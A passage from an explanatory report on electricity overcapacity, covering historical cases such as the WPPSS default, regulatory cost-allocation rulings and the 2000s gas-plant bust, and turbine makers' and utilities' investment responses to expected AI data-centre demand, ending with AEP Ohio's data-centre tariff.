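The original cost estimate for reactors 4 and 5 was $2.25 billion. By March 1981 the agency had sold exactly that amount of bonds, and the reactors were 16% and 11% complete. It borrowed to pay interest as well as construction costs, so each delay added to the debt. The interest rate on its bonds rose from 5.9% at the first sale in February 1977 to 12.4% in December 1980. The amount it still needed to raise grew from $3.2 billion after the first sale to $8.9 billion four years and thirteen sales later.

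In May 1981 a new budget raised the estimated cost of the two reactors to almost $12 billion, and the agency stopped construction. It abandoned them in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the Washington utilities, which had promised more than 68% of the payments, had lacked the authority to sign the contracts. Later rulings released the other utilities, and the agency defaulted, in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

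The SEC staff attributed the halt in construction to rising costs and the default to the court rulings. Falling demand forecasts also contributed to the project's problems between the rise in costs and the default. In 1980 the agency building the reactors asked the 88 utilities to change their contracts so that it could borrow for shorter periods. Some agreed, but others held back, partly because lower forecasts meant they might find no buyers for the expensive power they had promised to buy. In June 1981 the regional committee cut its forecast for 1990–91 by 2,277 MW, more than the 1,700 MW that the two reactors would have produced.

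Investors in the bonds for reactors 4 and 5 lost much of their money, though they recovered part of it through lawsuits. About a quarter of the bonds belonged to investment trusts that sold mainly to individuals. These buyers had little warning. Both main rating agencies kept the bonds at an A grade until construction stopped. In November 1980, managers at the agency building the reactors rejected an internal estimate that the five reactors would cost $4.4 billion more than budgeted, and the estimate was never published.

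Bonneville's customers paid for the first three reactors, although only one of them ever ran. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Bonneville had deferred the first when it was 60% complete and had cost $2.1 billion.

### Two tests for who pays

A state commission decides how a shareholder-owned utility divides a loss between its shareholders and its customers. *Utilities' Duty to Serve in an Era of End-Use Electrification* (Jermyn and Zimmerman, 2025) describes the two tests that commissions rely on. Under the prudence test, the commission judges whether the utility's decision was reasonable given what it knew at the time. Under the used-and-useful test, the commission judges whether the plant now serves customers and benefits them through lower costs or better service.

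A reactor that a utility ordered in 1972 on a reasonable forecast and cancelled in 1980 passes the prudence test but fails the used-and-useful test. Customers pay for it if the commission applies only the prudence test, while strict use of the used-and-useful test makes shareholders pay even though they did nothing unreasonable.

Most commissions compromised by letting the utility recover what it had spent on a cancelled project over several years, but without a full return on the money not yet recovered. The Energy Information Administration studied 21 cancelled projects and found that at least one commission did this in 16 of them, usually over ten years. If a utility lost $100 million and recovered $10 million a year for ten years, and investors could have earned 10% elsewhere, those payments would be worth only $61 million today. Shareholders and lenders would bear the other $39 million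 of the loss, before tax.

Taxes reduce that share, because the utility can deduct the whole loss from its taxable income in the year it cancels. For a typical ten-year case, the agency estimated how the cost was divided:

| Who pays | Share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Investors | 25–32% |
| Customers | 23–39% |
| Taxpayers | 36–46% |

Shareholders therefore paid about one-third of the cost of these cancellations, not all of it as is usually said. The share charged to customers also varied by state. New York's commission made customers pay the full cost, while Oregon's and Wyoming's made them pay nothing for some projects. Publicly owned utilities have no shareholders, so their customers had to pay everything unless the utility defaulted on its bonds.

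### The Iowa case: a working plant that was not needed

Commissions also had to deal with plants that utilities had finished but did not need. Kaufman, Kelly and Hemphill (1984) reported in *Commission Treatment of Overcapacity in the Electric Power Industry* that many utilities had far more capacity than they required. Missouri's commission had already shocked the industry by refusing a return on a plant it considered surplus.

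Colton's *Excess Capacity* (1985) follows one such dispute. In May 1981 the utility Iowa-Illinois Gas and Electric asked for a rate increase of about $14 million a year, mainly to pay for its 125 MW share of a new coal plant at Ottumwa. Iowa's commission agreed that the decision to build the plant had been prudent. It also agreed that the plant was useful, because it might cost less to run than the company's older ones.

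But the company's peak demand was only 953 MW. The commission allowed a reserve margin of 25%, for a total of 1,191 MW, and found that the company had 199 MW of capacity beyond that. It would have had 74 MW too much even without Ottumwa.

The commission thought it would be unfair to penalise a company that was 2% over the limit as heavily as one that had grossly overestimated demand. It therefore designed a penalty that grows faster than the excess:

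lost return = shareholders' return on all power plants × (excess ÷ total capacity) × (excess ÷ peak demand)

For Iowa-Illinois, the two ratios were 199 ÷ 1,390 = 14.3% and 199 ÷ 953 = 20.9%, so shareholders lost 3% of their return on the company's power plants. With twice the excess, they would have lost more than 10% under the same formula.

The company appealed, arguing that each of its plants was in use and that it had acted prudently. In a 1984 opinion by Justice McCormick, the Iowa Supreme Court held that a commission should look at the usefulness of all the plants together, since every plant can be running while the company as a whole has too many. The Iowa Legislature later chose a harsher rule. Its *Excess capacity* provision bars a utility from earning any return for shareholders on surplus capacity. Applied to the 1981 figures, the rule would have cost Iowa-Illinois shareholders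 about 14% of their return, nearly five times as much as the commission's formula.

### The Duquesne ruling

The most important American ruling on cancelled plants is the Supreme Court's *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). In 1967 Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power joined a group of utilities that planned seven reactors. The group cancelled four of them in 1980. By then Duquesne had spent $34.7 million on the four and Pennsylvania Power $9.6 million. The state commission found every decision prudent, including the cancellation, and let both companies recover the money from customers over ten years.

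In December 1982, shortly before the commission ruled on Duquesne's request, the state legislature passed a law that barred utilities from charging customers for a plant until it was "used and useful in service to the public". Pennsylvania's highest court decided that the law covered cancelled plants. The companies argued that the state had taken their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

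The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the Constitution protects a utility from rates that are unreasonable as a whole but does not guarantee recovery of each prudent investment. The loss was small, at 1.9% of Duquesne's rate base and 0.4% of its yearly revenue, and the commission had allowed its shareholders a return of 16.14%. The commission could also have legally reached the same result by letting the company recover its money and setting a slightly lower return.

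The court warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between methods, so that shareholders bore the losses on bad investments but never kept the gains on good ones. Three justices added that a court may have to count all prudent investment when it judges whether the overall return is fair. Still, the court allowed Pennsylvania to change the rules after the companies had spent the money. The state had reversed that change before the ruling, with a 1985 law that again let the commission approve cost recovery for cancelled plants.

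### The gas-plant boom

Companies with no captive customers built most of the next American surplus. A 1992 federal law made it easier for independent companies to build power plants and sell the output to utilities, and several states then opened their electricity markets to competition. High prices soon gave these companies a reason to build. In June 1998, hourly prices in the Midwest, normally around $30 per MWh, briefly reached $7,500. In 2000 and 2001, California had price spikes and rolling blackouts.

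Forecasts also encouraged construction. The federal government's *National Energy Policy* of May 2001 projected that electricity use would rise 45% by 2020, or 1.9% a year, and that the country would need at least 1,300 new power plants. That growth rate was modest by earlier standards, but use rose only about 10% over those two decades.

Companies in the United States added close to 200 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2004, about a quarter of the country's total generating capacity in 1999. Each company that saw high prices could reasonably decide to build, but nobody was responsible for the total. Some of the prices were misleading because traders at Enron and other companies had manipulated the California market.

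The price of natural gas then rose from about $2.30 per million British thermal units (the standard measure of gas's energy content) in 1999 to almost $9 in 2005. An efficient new gas plant needs about 7 million of those units to produce 1 MWh, so its fuel cost rose from about $16 to about $60 per MWh. Coal plants could sell power for less during most of the day, and in 2005 the country's most efficient gas plants produced only about 35% of what they could have produced by running at full capacity all year.

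NRG Energy, Mirant and the power-plant subsidiary of the California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2003. Calpine, one of the largest builders, followed in December 2005 with more than $20 billion of debt. Their shareholders and lenders took most of the loss. Customers generally did not pay for the idle plants, although California's customers did pay for about $40 billion of long-term power contracts that the state had signed at the height of its crisis.

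It is unclear how much of this damage slow demand caused. With faster demand growth, the plants would have run more often, but higher gas prices would still have hurt any company that had borrowed heavily on the assumption of cheap fuel. The plants proved useful after shale drilling brought gas prices down from about 2009. They replaced a good deal of coal power and by 2015 were running at about 56% of capacity, though most of the original shareholders had lost their money by then.

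### South Africa: from surplus to power cuts

Eskom, the state-owned company that supplies nearly all of South Africa's electricity, ordered a series of very large coal stations in the 1970s and early 1980s, when demand had been growing by about 7% a year. Growth slowed during the 1980s and almost stopped around 1990. By then, a government commission of inquiry had criticised Eskom's forecasting and investment. Eskom's capacity exceeded its peak demand by more than 40% by the early 1990s. The company temporarily closed three older stations and delayed work on a new one.

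Eskom also signed long-term contracts to sell its surplus power cheaply to aluminium smelters, including one at Richards Bay that opened in 1995 and one across the border in Mozambique that opened in 2000. Together the two smelters drew about 2 GW. The government connected millions of homes to the grid after the end of apartheid, and the economy recovered. Peak demand grew from about 25 GW in 1994 to more than 36 GW in 2007, or about 3% a year.

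The South African government predicted the timing of the shortage almost exactly. Its *White Paper on the Energy Policy of the Republic of South Africa*, published in December 1998, stated that surplus generating capacity would run out by about 2007 and that the government would probably have to decide on new capacity by the end of 1999.

The South African government did not decide on new generating capacity in time. Ministers wanted private companies to build part of it, and in 2001 the cabinet planned to reserve about 30% of generation for them. Few investors were interested, because customers had largely paid for Eskom's existing stations and Eskom sold their power for well below what power from a new plant would cost. In 2004 the government let Eskom build again. Its first large new station, Medupi, delivered no power until 2015.

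Power cuts began in South Africa in late 2007. In January 2008 Eskom told the big mining companies that it could not guarantee their supply, and most gold and platinum mines stopped work for several days. Eskom's coal stockpiles had run low, heavy rain had soaked the coal, and several units had broken down. Eskom had little spare capacity to cover these problems because the government had decided late to invest in new capacity. Its reserve margin had fallen to between 8% and 10%, compared with a target of 15%. President Thabo Mbeki had admitted in December 2007 that Eskom had been right to ask for investment and that the government had been wrong to refuse.

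South African customers first paid for the surplus capacity through their bills. From 2008, when there was too little capacity, they faced power cuts and price increases of about 25% a year for several years, while Medupi and a second large power station ran late and far over budget. Power cuts returned in 2014 and were at their worst in 2023.

### Britain: from shortage to surplus

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that ran power stations in England and Wales, struggled to meet demand in the early 1960s. In the very cold winter of 1962–63 it reduced voltages and cut off some customers.

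The British government's *National Plan* of 1965 set an ambitious target of 25% growth in output between 1964 and 1970, or 3.8% a year, and state-owned industries had to plan for it. In the mid-1960s the electricity industry expected peak demand in England and Wales to reach about 54 GW in the winter of 1970–71. The actual peak was below 40 GW. The economy had grown more slowly than planned, and natural gas from the North Sea had begun to compete with electric heating.

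The board ordered 47 generating units of 500 MW each, several times larger than most of its existing ones. Many of them opened late and broke down often at first, which hid the surplus for a while. By the late 1970s the board had about 56 GW of capacity for peaks of 42 to 44 GW, a margin of roughly 30%. It had by then raised its target margin to 28% because the new units had been so unreliable. The surplus was therefore small compared with the new target but large compared with the one the board had used in the 1960s.

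The surplus did not prevent power cuts. Households and factories lost power in 1972 and went short again in early 1974, when the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. Both shortages happened because industrial action by coal miners left power stations with too little coal.

The board had no shareholders, so customers and taxpayers paid for the unneeded plant. They also paid for the second half of the Drax coal station. In 1977 the government pressed the board to order it earlier than the board wanted, to keep British turbine makers in business.

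### Does surplus breed shortage?

The evidence that shortage leads to surplus is fairly good. In the gas boom, companies built where prices had spiked, and told their investors that this was the reason. In Iowa, utilities built in response to a forecast shortage. A commissioner recalled that in 1972 there was "near panic over the possibility of shortages" and that the commission called the utilities together to find more capacity, which led to the Ottumwa plant. Justice Harris of the Iowa Supreme Court noted in a later case that as late as 1976, Iowa-Illinois expected to be 302 MW short in 1984. Five years after making that forecast, it had a surplus.

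The British case is less clear. The winter of 1962–63 made the board and its ministers more willing to build, but the growth target alone would have justified most of the orders. South Africa is a counterexample, since the 2008 shortage led to the construction of two huge stations, but power cuts continued for more than fifteen years.

Evidence that surplus leads to shortage is weaker. South Africa is the strongest example, because its surplus kept prices too low for private investors, attracted the smelters that used it up, and made delay look harmless. But the government was correctly warned nine years in advance and could have acted, so the surplus made the shortage more likely but not inevitable.

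No capacity shortage followed Britain's surplus of the 1970s, and the power cuts of that decade had a different cause. The American gas surplus was not followed by a national shortage either. The American surplus of the early 1980s preceded the tight markets of 1998 to 2001, and utilities built little in between. But demand was catching up with supply anyway, and states were rewriting the rules on who could build, so the order of events is weak evidence that the surplus caused the tight markets.

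The difference between these cases is largely how fast demand grew afterwards. Suppose planners want a reserve margin of 15% and a new plant takes eight years, the time South Africa's government allowed in 1998. If no old plants close, they must order the next plant when the margin, counting everything already under construction, has fallen to:

(1.15 × (1 + growth)^8) − 1

| Demand growth per year | Margin at which to order |
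|---|---|
| 0.8% | 23% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 46% |

If demand grows by 3% a year, planners have to commit money to a new plant while available capacity is still nearly 50% above peak demand. Few governments or regulators would readily approve that, especially just after customers had paid for a surplus. A 35% margin is the right point to order a plant if demand grows by 2% a year, but about 12 years too early if it grows by 0.8%.

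## How past losses affect willingness to invest now

Turbine makers, private generators and utilities have to commit money years before anyone knows whether today's forecasts are right. Some of them lost heavily the last time demand fell short of expectations, and their executives still mention it. What they have ordered and built since 2025 is better evidence than these remarks of how much those losses discourage them from investing.

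### Gas turbine makers

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and the industry has had two slumps since 2000. Its annual output, adjusted for inflation, fell from $32 billion at the peak of the 2001 boom to $8 billion in 2003, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2025). Modern Power Systems reported that General Electric, which then owned GE Vernova's turbine business, cut staff and forecast that its US turbine orders and shipments would fall by at least 80% within two years. The second slump followed GE's 2015 purchase of the power business of Alstom, a French company. Orders for large turbines fell sharply, and GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division in 2017 and wrote off about $22 billion in 2018.

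Executives were still citing these slumps in March 2025. In Semafor's *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren't ready to bet on the AI boom* (2025), Tim Holt, a Siemens Energy board member, described boom and bust as "still in the DNA" of the industry. Bill Newsom, who ran Mitsubishi's power business in the Americas, recalled cancelled orders, unsold turbines and empty factory space. He expected that technology companies would never need some of the turbines they were ordering. Mitsubishi planned to raise output by about 30%, which he admitted was not enough to meet current demand.

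Within a year and a half all three companies had raised their plans.

| Company | Position in 2025 | Plan in summer 2026 | Firm orders, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW a year, no case yet for more | 24 GW a year in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | 53 GW |
| Siemens Energy | No new factories | Capacity for 50 large turbines (from 35) in 2027 and 100 medium ones (from 80) by 2028 | 69 GW |
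| Mitsubishi | About 30% more output | Double the 2024 capacity | 35 GW (large turbines) |

In October 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification for going beyond 20 GW, Utility Dive reported. Nine months later, GE Vernova (2026) told analysts that it would go to 30 GW.

Turbine makers are still expanding cautiously. GE Vernova is adding machines inside its existing factories, including in a $160 million expansion at its turbine plant in Greenville, South Carolina, according to Industrial Info Resources. In the first half of 2026 the company spent a combined $1.4 billion on research and capital equipment and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. In October it doubled its authorised share buybacks to $20 billion (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*). Mitsubishi's finance chief said that doubling capacity did not mean the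 company was seeking twice as many orders (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*).

Besides fear of another slump, high prices may explain this restraint. Three companies dominate the market, and they earn more per turbine when turbines are scarce. A new factory would lower the price of everything their old ones make. The orders GE Vernova booked in the first half of 2026 were priced more than 20% above those of late 2025. Other suppliers have seen an opportunity, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

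### What customer deposits changed

A buyer who wants a turbine in 2030 now pays GE Vernova to reserve a place in the queue, then converts the reservation into a firm order once the project has a site, a gas pipeline and a builder. In July 2026 the company had 63 GW of reservations on top of 53 GW of orders. It said customers' down payments were funding the whole expansion.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an expansion costs $500 million. It will earn $1.2 billion if the boom lasts and $150 million if orders collapse. The manufacturer breaks even if the chance that the boom lasts is:

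(500 − 150) ÷ (1,200 − 150) = 33%

Now suppose customers have paid $200 million in deposits, which the manufacturer keeps if they cancel. A collapse leaves it with $350 million, and the required chance falls to:

(500 − 350) ÷ (1,200 − 350) = 18%

A manufacturer that thinks the boom has a one-in-four chance of lasting would refuse to expand without customer deposits but would expand with them, even though its opinion of the boom and its memory of the last one are the same in both cases.

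GE Vernova also seems to follow a rule of thumb for adding capacity. An analyst on the July call recalled the company saying it might do so once contracts exceeded about five years of output. In October 2025 it expected to have nearly 70 GW under contract by December, or 3.5 years of work at 20 GW a year. By July 2026 it had 116 GW, or 5.8 years at the same rate. At 30 GW a year, those contracts would be less than four years of work.

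If orders fall sharply, the company can also use the extra capacity for overhauls. Its largest turbines need a major one about every four years. It has 130 of them running today and another 195 under contract, and Strazik expects to need some of the new capacity for this work by the mid-2030s.

Deposits did not prevent the last collapse. *Footnote to History*, an account of the former Westinghouse turbine business after Siemens bought it, describes suppliers in the late 1990s who rationed factory space and demanded reservation agreements and non-refundable deposits. It reports yearly sales of more than 60 GW at the top of that boom, compared with 9 or 10 GW at the mid-1980s peak. Manufacturers are better protected this time because they have expanded less. GE Vernova plans to grow from 20 GW to 30 GW, a 50% increase, over four years.

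Gas turbine makers' forecasts have become much more ambitious than their building plans. Utility Dive reported in August that Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, thinks the market could reach 120 GW a year. In November, the company's executives said that high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

### Transformers

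Transformer makers have been more willing to put up new buildings. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia in September 2025. Prolec GE, which GE Vernova now owns, is equipping a new building in North Carolina to double its output there to 420 medium-sized transformers a year. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer and switchgear capacity by about half by 2030.

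Part of the reason is probably that transformer makers have a steadier market. Utilities need transformers for every kind of power plant and have to replace old ones even when demand is flat, so a factory that opens in 2028 would keep some of its customers through an AI slump.

### Private generators

Private generators have mostly bought existing plants. Proctor (2026) reported in *LS Power Buying Nearly 5 GW of Gas-Fired Generation From NRG* that the investment company LS Power agreed in November 2026 to pay NRG Energy $4 billion for six gas plants with nearly 5 GW of capacity. Eighteen months earlier, NRG had agreed to buy about 13 GW of plants from LS Power, and neither sale added capacity to the grid.

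The price explains a good deal. LS Power is paying a little over $800 per kW. John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra Energy, one of the largest American power companies, said in 2025 that a new gas plant would cost about $2,400 per kW, three times what his company had paid in 2022. If lenders and shareholders need 10% of the purchase price each year, the two plants must earn:

- existing plant: $800 × 1,000 × 0.10 ÷ 365 = $219 per megawatt-day
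- new plant: $2,400 × 1,000 × 0.10 ÷ 365 = $658 per megawatt-day

PJM's capacity auctions in July and December 2025 both cleared at the price cap, about $330. At that price the existing plant earns about one and a half times what it needs. The new plant has to earn the remaining $328 by selling electricity, and in practice more, because PJM pays for less than a gas plant's full capacity. Each auction also fixes the price for only one year, while the new plant needs good prices for about twenty. An older plant will wear out sooner and burn more fuel, but the price difference is large enough to allow for that.

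A long contract removes most of the uncertainty about price. Constellation decided to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island only after Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for its output in 2024. Cheap loans have been less effective. Texas offers them to companies that build gas plants, but developers have withdrawn several of the projects the state selected. Engie said it withdrew because it could not get equipment in time.

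Some companies in this market, including NRG, went bankrupt after the gas-plant boom, so caution would not be surprising. But the figures above would also discourage a company with no past losses, so the shortage of new plants in PJM's July 2026 auction is weak evidence that the losses of 2003 still deter investment.

### Utilities and the incentive to build

Regulated utilities have the opposite incentive, because they earn a return on what they build. Averch and Johnson set out the argument in 1962 in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*. In their model a company chooses how much capital K and how much labour L to use. Its revenue is R, the wage is w, investors require a return of r, and the regulator allows a return of s, which is higher than r. The company maximises its profit:

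R − wL − rK, subject to R − wL ≤ sK

Each extra dollar of capital raises the profit that the regulator will permit, so the company keeps investing after a cost-minimising company would stop. It stops when the last unit of capital brings in revenue of:

r − λ(s − r) ÷ (1 − λ)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the regulator's limit binds. If investors require 7%, the regulator allows 7.6% and λ is 0.5, the company invests until the last dollar earns 6.4%, less than the 7% it costs. It will also prefer to own a power plant even when buying the same electricity from someone else would cost customers less.

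Economists who tested the theory on power plants in the 1970s disagreed. Léon Courville, Robert Spann and Craig Petersen each found evidence of too much capital in 1974 and 1975, but William Boyes found none in 1976. Later studies could make a better comparison, between states that had stopped regulating power plants' profits and states that had not. Meredith Fowlie showed in 2010 that when coal plants had to cut their nitrogen oxide emissions, plants that were still regulated were more likely to choose expensive equipment over cheaper alternatives. Using American rate cases since the 1980s, Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis estimated that raising the allowed return on equity by one percentage point increases new investment by about 5%. That effect is far too small to account for the current surge in spending.

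The model also leaves out some limits on utilities. Regulators usually set prices for several years at a time, so a utility that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the next review. It can also lose money on a plant that regulators judge unnecessary. Most importantly, the incentive to build reverses if the allowed return, s, falls below the cost of capital, r. This is roughly what happened in the 1970s, when utility shares traded below book value and each new plant made existing shareholders poorer. A utility could have built eagerly in 1968 and cancelled everything in 1980 while following the same rule.

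Today's allowed returns are high enough to make building attractive. In 2025 the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of shareholder-owned utilities, expected its members to invest more than $1.1 trillion between 2025 and 2029. AEP raised its five-year plan from $54 billion to $72 billion that October. By August 2026 it had secured 13 GW of gas turbines, which its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, called "a scarce resource", and he promised to stay aggressive (Howland 2026, *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines*). That capacity equals a little over half of the 24 GW of new demand that AEP's customers had committed to by 2030.

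Thomas Lyon and John Mayo (2005) found that utilities invested less after the losses of the 1980s, when regulators refused to let them recover the cost of certain plants. Other utilities under the same regulator mostly carried on as before, except for owners of nuclear plants. If utilities had concluded that regulators could no longer be trusted, the others would have cut back too.

### Regulators and consumer advocates

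Many consumer advocates now warn of a repeat of the 1980s. Some laws from the nuclear era remain in force, such as Iowa's limit on returns from surplus capacity. Others are being weakened. In 1976, Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for a plant before it was running, but in April 2025 the state allowed such charges for new gas plants.

A more recent loss came in South Carolina, where utilities abandoned two half-built reactors at the V.C. Summer site in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The legislature then repealed the law that had let them charge customers in advance. In 2025 Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility that held a share in the project, chose the investment company Brookfield to try to finish the reactors with private money. The state was still open to building, but it looked for private investors to take on the risk.

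Georgia's regulators had recently overseen the Vogtle nuclear project, whose two reactors opened seven years late at more than twice their original budget. In December 2025 they approved a large expansion plan from the same utility, Georgia Power, although the commission's staff had first recommended approving only part of it. They may have taken Vogtle as a warning about nuclear projects rather than about large investments in general, since most of the new capacity is gas plants and batteries. Voters had replaced two of the five commissioners a month earlier, after a campaign largely about electricity bills, but the new members had not yet taken office.

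### Those who fear shortage more

Grid operators and federal officials would take most of the blame for a blackout but little for excess generating capacity. In July 2025 the Department of Energy warned that expected outages could rise from about 8 hours a year to more than 800 by 2030 if plants closed on schedule. The calculation assumed that 104 GW would retire and developers would finish only 22 GW of reliable replacements, so it was closer to a worst case than a forecast. The department had already begun ordering old plants in Michigan and Pennsylvania to stay open.

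NERC, which now oversees grid reliability, found no high-risk region in its outlook for summer 2026, but analysts called this a reprieve (Larson, 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*).

Recent shortages have made some states quicker to build, but reacting to a past shortage, like reacting to a past surplus, can lead to the wrong investment. After rolling blackouts in August 2020, California ordered its electricity suppliers to buy 11,500 MW of new resources. Texas created its loan fund after the winter storm of February 2021, when operators cut off more than 4 million homes. Frozen equipment and a shortage of gas caused most of that failure, so insulating gas plants better would have helped more than building more of them.

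### Three explanations for caution

The best evidence that lived losses change later behaviour concerns households. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, used American surveys from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had lived through poor stock market returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. They gave each past year a weight that depends on a person's age:

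weight of the return k years ago ∝ (age − k)^λ

"Depression Babies" (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) estimates that people weight the investment returns they have lived through in proportion to their age at the time raised to a power, λ, of around 1.5. For a 55-year-old executive, last year has a weight of 54^1.5 = 397 and 2001, 25 years ago, has a weight of 30^1.5 = 164, so the turbine bust of 2001 would still count about 40% as much as last year. For a 40-year-old, the figure is 24%.

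Managers seem to behave similarly with other people's money. Malmendier, Geoffrey Tate and Jon Yan found in 2011 that chief executives who had grown up during the Depression avoided debt more than others. But building a turbine factory also requires approval from the board and the company's engineers, so one person's history probably matters less.

Companies could also be cautious even if past losses had no effect on them. When a project is irreversible and its value uncertain, a company does better to wait until the project is worth clearly more than it costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) gives a formula for how much more. With a 4% interest rate and a project that pays out 4% of its value a year, the company should invest when the project is worth 1.4 times its cost if that value varies by 10% a year, twice its cost if it varies by 20%, and 2.8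 times if it varies by 30%. Demand from AI companies is at the uncertain end of that range.

A third possibility is that companies want to build but can't, because workers and suppliers left the industry during the last slump. Holt mentioned shortages of labour, specialised components and qualified contractors. GE Vernova started hiring for its expansion a year ahead so that new workers could train beside experienced ones, and its increase to 24 GW depends on castings and forgings that arrive in 2027. Installation is also slow, and Strazik expects large turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 to start running in 2032 and 2033.

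These explanations lead to different predictions. If memory of past losses matters, companies with older executives or larger losses should expand less than rivals with the same orders and deposits. If caution is a response to current prices, contracts and deposits, it should fade within months of a change in them. If a shortage of skills is the constraint, companies should be spending heavily while output lags, and those that kept building through the slump should do better. South Korea never stopped building reactors, and Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus reported in 2016 that its costs had fallen while American costs rose. Standard designs explain some of that difference.

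Calculation best fits the turbine makers' behavior. GE Vernova changed its mind in nine months as deposits grew, while its memory of 2001 had not changed. That memory may explain why the companies initially asked for such large deposits, but nobody can test this with only three manufacturers that all lived through the same slumps.

### Cycles that need no mistakes

Sensible investors can still produce booms and busts. Andrew Ford, a researcher at Washington State University, simulated power-plant construction in the western US in 1999 and in California in 2001. In his models, investors build when they expect prices to cover the cost of a new plant. Construction lags behind demand and prices spike, then many plants open together and prices collapse. He compared the pattern to the cycles in commercial property. A steady payment for capacity, on top of the price of electricity, reduced the swings.

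A much simpler model shows why lead times matter. Demand and capacity both start at 100 GW, and demand grows by 2 GW a year. Each year investors order enough plants to cover that year's shortage, without counting the plants already under construction. With a three-year lead time, the first new plant opens in year 4. By then the shortage is 6 GW, but investors have ordered 18 GW. All of that is open by year 7, and another 4 GW opens in year 8, bringing capacity to 122 GW when demand is only 116 GW. Investors order nothing from year 6 through year 11, and the cycle starts again when demand overtakes capacity in year 12.

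| Lead time | Largest shortage | Largest surplus | Length of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 GW | None | No cycle |
| 3 years | 6 GW | 6 GW | 11 years |
| 6 years | 12 GW | 40 GW | 35 years |

Doubling the lead time from three years to six doubles the shortage but makes the surplus more than six times as large. Demand in this model is predictable, and investors order plants only when there is already a shortage. In reality, old plants close, which would shorten the long slump. Investors also know about some of their competitors' projects. If they counted every plant under construction, orders would settle at 2 GW a year and there would be no cycle. But many announced plants never open, so it is reasonable to ignore some of them, as Ford's investors do.

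Remembering past busts does not seem to prevent new ones. Cargo shipping has a long record of busts, yet Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson found in 2015 that shipowners still ordered too many ships when earnings were high. The owners overestimated how long high earnings would last and underestimated how many ships their competitors would order.

Power companies cannot order plants as freely today as investors do in the simple model. Turbine makers multiplied their output to supply the gas-plant boom of the early 2000s, but they are expanding more slowly now, which limits how large a surplus companies can build by the early 2030s. The slower expansion also lengthens the wait for each plant. In the model, a longer wait makes the eventual surplus worse if companies keep ordering until the shortage ends.

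## Who pays if the expected demand does not appear

When a private company builds a plant that nobody needs, its shareholders and lenders lose money, as they did after the gas-plant boom. A regulated utility, by contrast, adds the cost of a new line to its rate base and divides the yearly bill among its customers, so each pays more if an expected customer is missing. A state commission can use the prudence and used-and-useful tests to make shareholders absorb part of the cost, but rarely all of it.

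### How the cost moves

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on a substation and line for one data centre. It recovers the money in equal parts over 30 years and earns a 7% return on whatever it has not yet recovered. Ignoring taxes and operating costs, the charge for the first year is:

500 ÷ 30 + 500 × 0.07 = $51.7 million

The data centre closes after year 8. By then it has paid $381 million, but $247 million of that was return and only $133 million reduced the original cost. The other customers must cover the remaining $367 million of the original cost, plus return. They would pay $662 million over the next 22 years, including $42 million in year 9.

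| Data centre leaves after year | Cost not yet recovered | Charge to others in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $433 million | $47 million |
| 8 | $367 million | $42 million |
| 12 | $300 million | $38 million |
| 20 | $167 million | $28 million |

If the line is ready on time but the data centre opens two years late, the charges for those years come to $102 million. The loss is smaller if another company takes over the site, which is more likely near a large city than in open country.

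Utilities usually pool the cost of a data centre's line with the rest of the network and charge every customer according to its share of peak demand. A data centre that contracts for 300 MW but draws 150 MW then pays for half the capacity the utility built for it.

### The terms of AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centres in March 2023. In July 2025, the state's utility commission ordered it to create a data-centre tariff and adopted a settlement that the utility had reached with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025). The tariff covers new data centres larger than 25 MW. Applicants must own a specific site or have exclusive rights to it, according to the law firm Vorys. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* lists the main financial terms.

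The minimum monthly payment protects other customers when a data centre is smaller than planned. The data centre pays for at least 85% of the capacity in its contract, even if it uses less. If the charge is $10,000 per MW a month, a data centre with a 300 MW contract that draws 150 MW pays $2.55 million a month instead of $1.5 million. The minimum rises in steps during the first four years, while the customer installs its servers.

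In the example above, a customer that stayed for all 12 years of the contract would still leave $300 million of the original cost unrecovered. Closing that gap would require a much longer contract or faster recovery of the cost.

A customer that leaves early owes an exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments. If the data centre in the example left after year 8, the fee would be about $105 million, a little over a quarter of what remained.

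The customer must also post collateral worth half of its minimum charges unless it meets strict credit standards. Without collateral, an exit fee is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt, because the utility has to wait with the other creditors to be paid.

Paying for upgrades in advance would protect other customers better than any of these terms. If the data centre paid the $500 million before construction, the utility would have no upgrade costs to recover when the data centre left. But a utility generally can't earn a return on equipment that a customer has paid for, so its shareholders do better with a long contract. Developers also prefer to spread the cost over many years. AEP Ohio required applicants to pay in advance for a study, which costs far less than a line.

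The tariff covers only part of the risk. Ohio separated power generation from the wires about 25 years ago, so AEP Ohio does not build power stations for its customers, and the minimum payments cover only the network.

### How far the pipeline shrank

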